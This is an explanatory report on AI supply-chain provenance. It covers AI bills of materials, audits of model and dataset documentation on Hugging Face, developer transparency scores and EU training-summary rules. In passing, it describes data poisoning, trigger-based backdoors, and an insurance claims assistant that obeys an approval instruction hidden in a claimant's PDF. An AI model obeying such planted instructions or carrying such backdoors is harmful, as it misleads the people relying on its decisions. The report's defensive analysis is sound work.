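# Unknown components and untraced training data as a source of AI vulnerabilities

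## What an AI system is made of, and what it means not to know

An AI system is software that relies on one or more trained models. Few organisations make every part of one. A company that wants a chatbot or a fraud detector usually takes a model that another company trained, on data that other people collected, and runs it with libraries that volunteers maintain. A component is anything that goes into an AI system or that the system depends on: a dataset, a model, a software library, a configuration, an outside service. Organisations that train or modify models are developers, those that build on, buy or deploy someone else's model are adopters, and many are both.

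Neither group can always say what its components contain or where they came from. People who work on AI security often treat this ignorance as a source of vulnerabilities in its own right. In a typical statement of this view, Ngo, a Microsoft author writing for the software-security group SAFECode, says that untracked or poorly documented components can pose hidden risks that end in security breaches or model failures. This view combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

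### The components, in the order in which they enter

To make a general-purpose language model, a developer first gathers pretraining data, a very large amount of text taken mostly from the internet, and trains the model to predict what comes next in it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FineWeb, a collection of refined web text with 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes, which is more than anyone could read. This stage produces a base model, which can be trained further to make other models.

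This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers written by people, rankings of answers, or records from a particular trade. Whether a dataset counts as pretraining or fine-tuning data depends on how it is used. Hohensinner and colleagues note that the same dataset can be used to pretrain one model and fine-tune another. They also note that datasets change over time and that earlier versions may become inaccessible.

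Synthetic data is text or images generated by a model, and developers use it at either stage. If nobody outside the generating model's developer knows what that model was trained on, anyone who trains on its output adds what Hohensinner and colleagues describe as a second layer of unknown sources. Bias or proprietary text can pass from the first model to the second, and a list of the second model's training documents would not show it.

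Most adopters start from a finished model. They download a base model or a fine-tuned version of one. They may also attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that changes the model's behaviour without retraining all of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that with generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A vulnerability in one base model can therefore affect a wide range of applications whose makers had no part in training it.

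The model arrives as a file, and it needs software libraries to load and run. Both can carry ordinary malware. Some file formats allow code that runs as soon as a user opens the model. For this reason, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of New Zealand and seven other countries, recommends formats that hold weights but no executable code. The guidance also describes a 2024 case in which an attacker compromised a published AI library, so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware.

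The remaining components come in while the system is running. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches when it receives a question, copying relevant passages into the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can log which documents were supplied for each answer and delete a bad one. Outside services include web search, tools that the model can call, and models hosted by another company. The adopter never holds these services as files and may not notice when their providers change them. NCSC-NZ also counts hardware as a component, but finds that most hardware risks mirror those of conventional computing.

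### Provenance, lineage and traceability

Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it and what they did to it. Lineage is the chain of earlier datasets or models from which a dataset or model derives. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) uses the word in this sense, while Hohensinner and colleagues use it more widely, for every transformation of a dataset over its life. Traceability is the ability to work backwards from a behaviour or fault to the component that caused it, and forwards from a component to every system that uses it.

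Good records are enough to trace forward from a part to the systems that contain it, because if every system has a complete list of its parts, one can search the lists. Tracing backward from a model's behavior to the data that caused it is harder, because a model's weights do not link back to the data that shaped them. A developer could have a perfect list of ten thousand training datasets and still not know which of them caused a particular mistake. One can look for a document that agrees with the model's output, but Hohensinner and colleagues point out that this only simulates a trace, because a source that would justify the output may not have caused it.

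### From the SBOM to the AIBOM

Software engineers already have a tool for the forward search, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components and how they relate. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, compares it to a nested list of ingredients, in which each component has subcomponents, which have their own. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026), the first standard, SPDX, appeared in 2011 to track software modules and their licences, and CycloneDX followed in 2018 and was designed for security.

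A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps an organisation find out whether a newly disclosed flaw affects it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a logging library that was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Organisations urgently needed to know whether they had the library at all, perhaps inside something they had bought. With a full SBOM, an organisation can find out in minutes. CISA emphasises that if a component is not on the SBOM, the recipient should also be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them, but this conclusion is sound only if the SBOM is complete.

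An ordinary SBOM is incomplete for an AI system. CISA's guidance allows an SBOM to omit files that are not code, such as datasets and model weights. The guidance also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A model still operates after its training data is deleted, so on a strict reading the data is not a dependency. The AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, therefore extends the SBOM to models, datasets and their provenance. Zhang and colleagues record that CycloneDX added fields for models and data in 2023 and SPDX did so in 2024. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since agreed on a voluntary list of fields.

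### What counts as a vulnerability

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong or attacker-chosen output, to extract private information, or to bypass restrictions on its use. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit for one of these goals. An accidental labelling error in a dataset is a fault but not a vulnerability in this sense. Still, tracing the error to its source is much like tracing an attack, and evidence about one is relevant to the other.

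Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers collect data from the open web, so an attacker can poison it without breaking into any system, by publishing or editing pages that a crawler will pick up or by contributing records to a public dataset. Poisoning can degrade the model generally or change its behavior only in specific cases. In a dataset of insurance claims, for example, an attacker might mark every inflated invoice from one repair shop as honest and leave the other records unchanged. NCSC-NZ warns that poisoning is hard to detect because datasets are so large and complex, especially where the data was already bad at its source.

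A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. An attacker can create one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the response they want, or by altering the weights directly and passing the model on. Because the model otherwise performs normally, an adopter can test its accuracy on any number of ordinary cases and find nothing wrong, unless one happens to contain the trigger. Provenance looks attractive as a defence mainly because knowing who made a model, and from what, might settle whether it is safe when inspecting it does not.

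### Three ways of not knowing

Sometimes nobody recorded the information. For example, a researcher might merge four datasets without noting which versions they used. Neither a request nor a law compelling disclosure will help, because there is nothing to disclose. People can only reconstruct the history from the evidence that survives, or document the gap. Friedman and Leiserson call a documented gap a known unknown, and want it included in the record like any other entry.

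In other cases the developer has the information but withholds it. Friedman and Leiserson observe that this is true of many of the largest commercial models, whose makers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Ngo adds privacy as a motive, for instance when the data comes from patients, and expects that a closed model's AIBOM may list little beyond a vendor name, a version and a file hash. Contracts, regulation and confidential audits can all be used to obtain information that a developer withholds.

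Developers also state some things that nobody else can check, and technical safeguards only partly help with this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file changes. If the hash of a downloaded dataset matches the one its publisher posted, the file arrived intact, but NCSC-NZ cautions that a match doesn't rule out changes made before publication. A dataset poisoned before its hash was posted would therefore pass the check. Digital signatures have a similar limit. According to CISA, a signature on an SBOM assures the recipient of who signed it and that nobody altered it afterwards, but showing that the SBOM is accurate and complete takes other kinds of evidence.

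A blank field in a software bill of materials (SBOM) can mean that its author does not know the information or is withholding it. The 2021 rules for SBOMs put both cases under "known unknowns", a term that organisations complained was ambiguous. CISA now asks authors to state which applies when an item is missing.

### What ignorance can do, and what it cannot

One way to judge how much ignorance contributed to a failure is to ask what complete and truthful records would have changed. In some cases, they would have kept the weakness out of the system. For example, an adopter who could see that a model descended from an anonymous upload might have chosen another. In cases like Log4Shell, the weakness would still have got in, because nobody knew of the flaw when they installed the library, but records would have shortened the later search for affected systems.

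Many attacks work even when the developer can account for every training document. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or document that the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on deployed language models, including this one, to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Evasion attacks, in which someone crafts an input to get past a spam filter or an intrusion detector, also work when all the training data is known.

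The claim that ignorance is a root of AI vulnerabilities then comes apart into steps, each of which could turn out false:

1. Developers and adopters lack provenance for many of the components they use. A survey of real components would refute this if most of them had usable records.
2. Components of unknown origin can carry weaknesses that survive into the finished system. This fails if filtering or later training reliably removes them.
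3. With better records, someone would have rejected, cleaned or tested the component before using it. This fails wherever the harmful component had impeccable papers, or where people have the records and do not read them.
4. Once a fault appears, missing records slow or prevent the search for its source. This fails if examining the model can do the same job.
5. Without records, or some way to check them, nobody has good grounds for trusting the data. This fails if tests of the data or the model can supply those grounds instead.
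6. Keeping and verifying records reduces the harm in practice, which one can only learn by trying it.

The third step is easy to miss, but without it, ignorance may accompany vulnerabilities without causing any.

### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that reads incoming claims and recommends whether to pay them, query them or refer them to the fraud team. Its engineers download a model that a small company fine-tuned from a large developer's base model. They train it further on three datasets: a public collection of accident descriptions, a public collection of repair invoices, and a set of labelled claims bought from a data broker. They also give it a retrieval store of policy documents and past correspondence. Eight months later, a security advisory reports that someone tampered with the repair invoice dataset for several weeks, adding records in which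 a certain phrase always appears with an approval.

The insurer now has these questions to answer.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Do we use this dataset? | The list of datasets in the assistant's AIBOM, with names and identifiers |
| Do we have the altered version? | Version or download date, and a hash to compare with the one in the advisory |
| Did the broker's dataset draw on it? | The lineage of the purchased dataset |
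| Did the downloaded model, or its base model, learn from it? | Model lineage, and the training-data record of each model in the chain |
| Did any synthetic data come from a model trained on it? | Provenance of the synthetic data: which model generated it, and how |
| Did our own cleaning remove the altered records? | The processing history of the dataset |
| Did anyone copy the invoices into the retrieval store? | A description of the system's data flow, and the store's own log |
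| Which other products of ours contain the dataset? | An inventory of all systems, searchable by component |
| Which claims did the affected versions handle? | Operating logs that note the model version for each claim |
| Did the altered records change any recommendation? | None; this takes tests of the model |

Most of the records fit into fields that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group or Friedman and Leiserson propose. The operating logs do not belong in a list of components, and no such list can answer the last question, which is about behaviour.

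The insurer gets through the first two rows in an afternoon. Its engineers kept the file, and the hash matches the altered version. It also matches the hash on the publisher's site, which is why nobody noticed the change at the time. Then the insurer has to ask other people. The broker replies that its sources are confidential. The small company that fine-tuned the model remembers using "some public invoice data" but has no list. The developer of the base model states that it excluded the dataset, but offers no way to check. Even if the insurer retrains without the invoices, it won't know whether they are gone, since they may also be in the purchased claims or in the model it started from.

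Better records might have kept the tampered invoices out if the publisher had disclosed that anyone could add data without review and the insurer had looked elsewhere as a result. If the publisher was reputable and the tampering skilful, better records probably would not have kept the invoices out and could only have shortened the months-long search for them. A claimant who hides an instruction to approve the claim in the text of an attached PDF may succeed against the assistant whether or not the insurer finds out what is in its data.

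## Audits of public models and datasets

Researchers can partly measure how often people lack provenance for the components they use, and have done most of this work on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets. Anyone can upload a model there. Uploaders may add a model card, a page of text on the model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. They may also fill in a few machine-readable fields at the top of the card, including fields for the licence, training datasets and base model. Programs that generate AIBOMs rely heavily on these fields, as do most auditors.

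### A completeness score for 97,940 models

The largest test of AIBOMs made from such pages is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026). The researchers collected the records of 2,942,466 public models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads (about 3%), and ran each one through a free generator from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security tools and guidance. The generator reads a model's page and files, writes an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format, and scores it out of 100. The researchers did not fill in information that publishers had left out.

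The generator sorts fields into five categories, each with a weight *W*, and computes:

> category score = *W* × (fields present ÷ fields in the category)
>
> final score = *P* × (sum of the five category scores)

*P* is a penalty factor. Two or three missing "critical" fields take 10% off the total, and four or more take 20% off. Five or more missing "important" fields take 5% off, on top of any other penalty.

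The mean score was 54.31 and the median 54.10. Half of the models scored between 50.9 and 58.1, and none scored below 46.6 or above 68.7. The median coverage in each category gives a picture of a typical model:

| Category | Weight | Median coverage | Points earned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 85.5% | 17.1 | 2.9 |
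| Model card | 30 | 16.7% | 5 | 25 |
| External references | 10 | 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.6 | 42.4 |

A 5% penalty reduces 57.6 to 54.7, which is close to the real median. The penalty probably applied to nearly every model, because the category means add up to 57.0, and 5% less than that is 54.2.

The typical model loses the most points on its model card. On average, the AIBOMs contain 19.5% of the card's fields. They list training datasets for 38,542 models (39%), training settings for 25%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Only 19 models have a figure for energy consumption. The 12 points lost under metadata come from three fields worth 4 points each: the model's domain, its compliance with standards, and its degree of autonomy. The missing external reference is usually a research paper, which only 13.5% of models link to.

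Text-generation models make up 84% of the sample, so the averages mostly describe them. Adding up the groups that Erfan and colleagues report for five tasks gives the following shares:

| Task | Models | Name a dataset | State technical limitations | Have a safety-risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 82,591 | 38% | 16% | 9% |
| Image and text to text | 3,090 | 33% | 20% | 21% |
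| Text to image | 1,648 | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| Text classification | 1,266 | 57% | 36% | 13% |
| Image classification | 1,082 | 84% | 20% | 4% |

Image classifiers have the best dataset documentation and the worst safety documentation, so a publisher who fills in one field can't be relied on to fill in the others. Among text generators, 62% of models with both a paper and a named dataset also state limitations, against 7% of those with neither. The pattern reverses among image classifiers, where 14% of models with both state limitations, against 26% of those with neither. Nearly a fifth of the whole sample, 18,667 models, have no licence, dataset or paper listed.

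### How much of the score comes from the tool

Some fields have the same value for every model, so it is doubtful that they measure anything about publishers. The generator itself fills in the four required fields, which include the format's name and a serial number, so every model starts with 20 points regardless of what its publisher did.

Seven model-card fields are empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs, including intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics and information about training. Some publishers in the sample very likely wrote down what their model was for, since Hugging Face's card template has a section on uses, as Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*. The generator probably fails to find the text or to put it in the right field. Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction rules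 may influence which fields appear.

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) gives an example involving a version of OLMo 2, an openly documented language model. The OWASP generator correctly identified the model's technical paper but reported energy consumption as missing, even though the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

The tool also errs in the other direction, because the score counts a model description as present even when it is only placeholder text. Almost every AIBOM has a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contain more than placeholder text.

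This leaves publishers with little influence over their scores. The lowest coverage in each category adds up to 49.1 points, which the 5% penalty reduces to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. A model with almost no documentation thus gets about 47, and the best-documented one gets 69. The mean of 54 therefore does not mean that about half of what one needs to know is documented.

The individual fields that vary from model to model are better evidence, especially the 39% for datasets. The published results have no field for the base model, so a fine-tuned model whose base model is unknown could score as well as any other. Many of the 269 models that share the top score are compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and a copy's score depends on its page, regardless of who made it.

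### Datasets and parents across the whole site

The figure of 39% applies only to models that people download fairly often. Two other teams counted declarations across the entire site. Stalnaker and colleagues mapped 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets as of July 2024. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, needed to know which models were related so that they could store each one in less space by saving only its differences from a similar model.

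| Audit | Date of data | Models | Name a base model | Name a training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | July 2024 | 760,460 | 15.4% | 9.9% |
| Lan and colleagues | March 2026 | 2,751,212 | 25.8% | not counted |
| Erfan and colleagues | July 2026 | 97,940 (over 100 downloads) | not reported | 39.4% |

The teams counted slightly differently (Lan and colleagues accept only "usable" entries), so the measured rise between 2024 and 2026 is only approximate. *modelDNA* (2026) cites another count that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. In every count, most models on the site had no parent listed, and in 2024 over 90% had no training dataset listed.

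Popular models are better documented than others, but still not well. Lan and colleagues found the base model missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models, and for over 88% of those in the bottom two-fifths. Stalnaker and colleagues closely examined the 187 most popular models and found that 30% named a training dataset, three times the rate for the site as a whole.

Some of these blanks are correct, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. Six of the ten most common model names in the 2024 data belong to small game-playing programs, which people train as exercises, often using a simulator instead of a dataset. But these programs account for only about 18,000 models, or 2.4% of the total. Lan and colleagues class 99.6% of the models on the site as fine-tuned from another model. If that is even roughly right, nearly all the blanks are omissions. Eight of the 187 popular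 models were compressed versions of other models and so must have had a parent, yet none of the eight had one listed in the field provided.

Missing documentation also limits what other audits can find. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licence terms get lost along the supply chain, could cover only the 7.1% of models that declare their training data. Anyone tracing a chain of components has to start where someone has recorded the links, so what we know about chains comes from the better-documented part of the site.

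### Wrong, broken and ambiguous entries

Even when publishers fill in the fields for base models and training datasets, the entries may not identify what they used. In the 2024 data, Stalnaker and colleagues found 675 models that named themselves as their own base model and another 2,501 base-model entries that matched nothing on the site. They also could not match 34,159 dataset entries to any public dataset, probably because of deletions, typing errors, datasets hosted elsewhere, and people who typed a description instead of a name. In 1,416 cases, the field for training datasets contained the name of a model. The publisher may have made a mistake or trained on that model's output, but it is impossible to tell which from the record.

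Models are hard to trace partly because publishers refer to them by name, although every model also has a unique identifier. The team found 596 models that had been renamed, and older references don't update automatically. In 16,477 cases, a publisher gave a base model's name without its owner, as in "roberta-base". That probably means the popular model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name. A probable match isn't good enough for someone tracing a tampered model, because an attacker can also upload a model under a familiar name.

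Broken dataset references were still common a year later. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a study of licences using data from August 2025, collected 12,514 different references and matched 10,193 of them. Nearly one in five could not be matched.

All of these errors can be found by inspecting the records alone, but a false entry that looks plausible cannot. Lan and colleagues observe that users often copy the fields from someone else's page or edit them in ways that break the true lineage. *modelDNA* describes declared parentage as an honour system and offers software that compares models' weights to check whether two are related. None of the site-wide counts included that comparison, so they don't show how many of the declared parents are correct.

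Errors matter more in long chains of descent. The median chain among the 53,151 that Stalnaker and colleagues could reconstruct had four models, and the longest had 40. In 83% of the chains, the owner of the last model owned no other model in the chain. Someone who adopts the last model usually depends on several strangers to have filled in the field correctly.

Good records also get lost when a component passes from one owner to the next. Jewitt and colleagues looked at datasets and models whose publishers had included both the full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 28% of the models trained on such datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 6% of the applications built on such models kept the model's notice. A missing notice creates no security weakness, but it does remove a record of who made the component. These licences require people to pass the notice on, so information that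 nobody is required to pass on is probably lost at least as often.

### Following the links

Publishers often put information in a technical paper or a code repository and only link to it from the card. Xu and colleagues measured how much more an auditor learns by following those links. They checked 77 documents, including the cards, for disclosures on 20 matters of ethical sourcing, such as consent, privacy, licensing, pay and emissions. The documents covered 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers.

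A language model read each document and answered five questions about each matter, in order of difficulty. Does the document mention it? Does it go beyond claiming to have considered it? Does it name a particular object, process or party? Could an outsider identify that thing? Is there something to check, such as a link or a figure? The score is the number of yeses before the first no. In a sample of 230 scores, about 76% exactly matched those given by human readers.

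Much of the information missing from the model cards was in linked documents, but much of it was not there either. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone. It rose to 2.58 when the researchers added the publisher's own documents referenced in the machine-readable fields, to 2.71 with links in the card's text, and to 2.82 with third-party documents, mainly dataset cards. The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. The average for contamination (whether anyone had checked the quality of the training data and its overlap with test data) rose from 0.50 to 2.46, while the average for informed consent rose only from 0.50 to 1.08.

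The results on training data qualify the 39% in the July study. Nine of the 26 models named at least one dataset in the field for training data. Six of those nine had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and five of the six listed only their fine-tuning data, omitting the far larger pretraining data. For four of these five, following the base-model links for up to three steps led to a model that did declare its pretraining data. The fifth, an IBM Granite model, listed itself as its base model. A model can therefore count as having declared its datasets while leaving most of its training data unlisted, and the base-model field may be the only way to find the rest.

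Opening links brings errors of its own, because the document at the other end may describe something else:

- The paper for StarCoder2 gives emissions for the two smaller versions and promises a figure for the largest later. An automatic reading credits the largest version with the figures for the other two.
- The code repositories linked from two older Qwen models have new names and now describe Qwen3.
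- The page of BigCode, which publishes StarCoder, describes the training data of two generations of the model. The first used only permissively licensed code, while the second also used code with no licence. The automatic reader took the second description as evidence about the first model.
- Code Llama's card and its paper give different totals for emissions, because the paper's authors updated it after a later release.

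The third of these would mislead an adopter who wanted to know what a model was trained on, even though every sentence on the page was true. These mistakes barely changed the averages, but they matter to someone investigating a fault, who needs the right answer for one particular model.

The 26 models were all official releases from established publishers, so they are probably better documented than most. Xu and colleagues also scored how specific and checkable the disclosures were, but did not test whether they were true.

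### The hand search of 2023

Three years earlier, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers had done much of this work by hand. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. People had been treating each collection as a single object, and the group wanted to trace its contents from the original text through each round of selection and repackaging.

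For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported on Hugging Face, GitHub and the research index Papers with Code, and in the dataset's own paper. Then they looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had attached to the data itself, as opposed to the code released with it. They also recorded who had made the dataset and where its text came from, for which volunteers scanned about 500 academic papers. They found that the original sources were often lost or little known after datasets had been repackaged several times. For 7% of datasets, the sources included web pages that the makers had not identified.

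GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code each listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The hand search reduced that share to 31%. The licences that the sites did list were often wrong. GitHub's label was more permissive than the true licence for 29% of all the datasets, Hugging Face's for 27%, and Papers with Code's for 16%. This seems to have usually happened because a contributor assumed that the code's licence also covered the data, which is an easy mistake to make when someone other than the dataset's creator fills in the record.

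The audit covered licences much more thoroughly than security, and it provides little evidence about whether the data was safe to train on. It is useful here because it checked whether missing licence information could be found elsewhere. Hugging Face listed no licence for 1,289 of the datasets, and the annotators found one for 894 of them, or 69%. In those cases the information was public but missing from the site's record.

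### What an empty field can mean

Other attempts to find missing information had mixed results. Stalnaker and colleagues checked the 100 most downloaded models that had no licence tag and found a licence elsewhere for only 16, more than half of them on a linked GitHub page. The share may be lower than the 69% for the 2023 datasets because most of those datasets came from academics who had written papers about them. Effort may also explain the difference, since one person checked the models, while a team with legal experts checked the datasets.

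*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models with the base-model field removed. A simple search for model names in the text of the card still identified the correct parent in 54.3% of cases. However, the field had originally been filled in for all of these models, and publishers who fill it in may also be more likely to mention the parent in the text. The search might well do worse on models whose publishers left the field blank.

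There is no similar figure for training data, the component that matters most for poisoning. Training data is harder to annotate than a licence, which is a short standard text, or a parent model, which has a name. A list of training datasets can be long, partial, or spread over several papers, so an annotator who finds some of the datasets can't tell whether there were others.

Even after a thorough search, an auditor cannot tell whether a publisher never kept a record or is withholding it. One image model from OpenAI had 5.8 million downloads and an almost empty card. OpenAI had trained the model itself, so someone there presumably knew what had gone into it. Hugging Face's staff wrote the cards for two Microsoft models because the team that released them had not. The site also held 1,727 models called "my_awesome_model", and many of their owners may have no notes to publish.

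At first, it makes little difference to the insurer with the tampered invoices which of these it is dealing with. Either way, it can't tell from a model's page whether the model learned from the invoices. The audits are good evidence that adopters of public models are usually in this position, at least if they rely on information a program can read. They are much weaker evidence about what developers know, since developers may know more than they publish. The audits also did not test whether models with blank fields have more weaknesses than models with completed ones. Stalnaker and colleagues write that finding out why so many models name no dataset would require interviewing or surveying their developers.

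## What the largest developers disclose about their training data

An empty field on a public model page may mean that nobody recorded the information. This is less likely with the largest developers. IBM puts the cost of data processing for one fairly small model at $4 million, and a company that spends that much on data almost certainly keeps some record of where it came from. The record may have gaps, but how much of it the company publishes matters most to outsiders. Researchers have scored developers on this since 2023, and the European Union and California now require some disclosure by law.

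### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies that make them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the upstream resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and money, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Twelve of the upstream indicators are about how the company acquired its data, three are about how it processed the data, and five are about the data's properties: its size, its languages, its subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it.

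The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, and the team gathered public information on six more. Two people scored each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

The indicators on data are fairly lenient. For each way of acquiring data, they cover only the five largest sources. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks certain information and naming the party that has it. Even so, the average company earned 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, compared with an overall average of 41%.

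| Company | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% |
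| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |

(The paper gives two totals each for Anthropic and Meta. The ones above fit the published average.)

OpenAI earned one of the twelve points for data acquisition, Anthropic three and Google four. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although newspapers have reported many licensing deals. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of the models in question but disclosed little about where the data came from, earning between two and four of the twelve points each.

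The scores partly reflect how much companies cooperated. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers, and for 59% of the upstream indicators they were the only companies to earn a point. But Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed little about data even though they wrote their own reports.

The models were the companies' flagships in May 2025, and most of the companies have since replaced them. No newer edition of the index seems to have appeared. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 results as current in July 2026, and commentators were citing them in late October.

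### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers also made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", whereas now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

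About two-thirds of the headline fall is due to a change in which companies were scored. Four companies were new in 2025, and they averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by roughly six points, from about 55 to 49.

The six-point drop is an average of very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Harder indicators can't fully explain the losses, because some companies stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power. But only nine indicators stayed the same, so there is no good way to tell how much of the remaining drop came from harder indicators and how much from greater secrecy.

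None of this affects the finding on data very much, since training data was among the most opaque topics in all three editions.

### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The duty began on 2 August 2025 and covers free and open-source models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

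Companies must use an official template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the detail required depends on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the company names the large ones.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it discloses little, on the reasoning that the rightsholders signed the contract and already know.
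- For private datasets obtained from anyone else, it gives names only if the datasets are publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- For web pages, it names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the period of collection, the kinds of content, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Small companies can stop at the top 5% or 1,000 domains.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated the data if they are on the market, and otherwise describes them.

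The company reports the total amount of text, images and so on by choosing one of three very broad ranges, and it does not have to disclose the exact mix of sources. It also does not have to report documents that a system retrieves while running, unless the model learns from them. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its legal provider reports only the data it added and names the model it started from, so readers must go through each model's summary to trace the full history.

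The Commission gives five purposes for the summary: helping people enforce copyright, protecting personal data, checking the data's diversity, supporting research, and keeping markets competitive. Security is not among them, although research into the risks of a dataset is close to it. The AI Office may verify that a company has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular content went into the model, so a summary that omitted an embarrassing source could pass.

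### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been collecting and grading these documents. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which splits the template into 242 small requirements. An evaluator scores each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the score by the requirement's importance, and a second evaluator checks the work. Averages of these scores produce two letter grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

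The grades measure how well a company filled in the template, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI states that it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and its summary earned a B+ and an A. The evaluators also did not have the training data to compare with the summaries, so "correct" does not mean they confirmed what went into the model.

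In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found four training data summaries, none from a leading developer, and one document that resembled a summary (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). The best summary, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The document that resembled a summary, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows the laws on personal information. The researchers argued that if small open-source teams could produce good summaries, well-funded laboratories could too.

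The large developers began to publish summaries of their training data as enforcement approached. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the summaries' average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contained 80 summaries by 2 December, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

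The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the best-known developers' grades stayed low. All six graded OpenAI summaries received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Google's a C+ and a C, and Meta's a C and a D+. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France received the highest grades.

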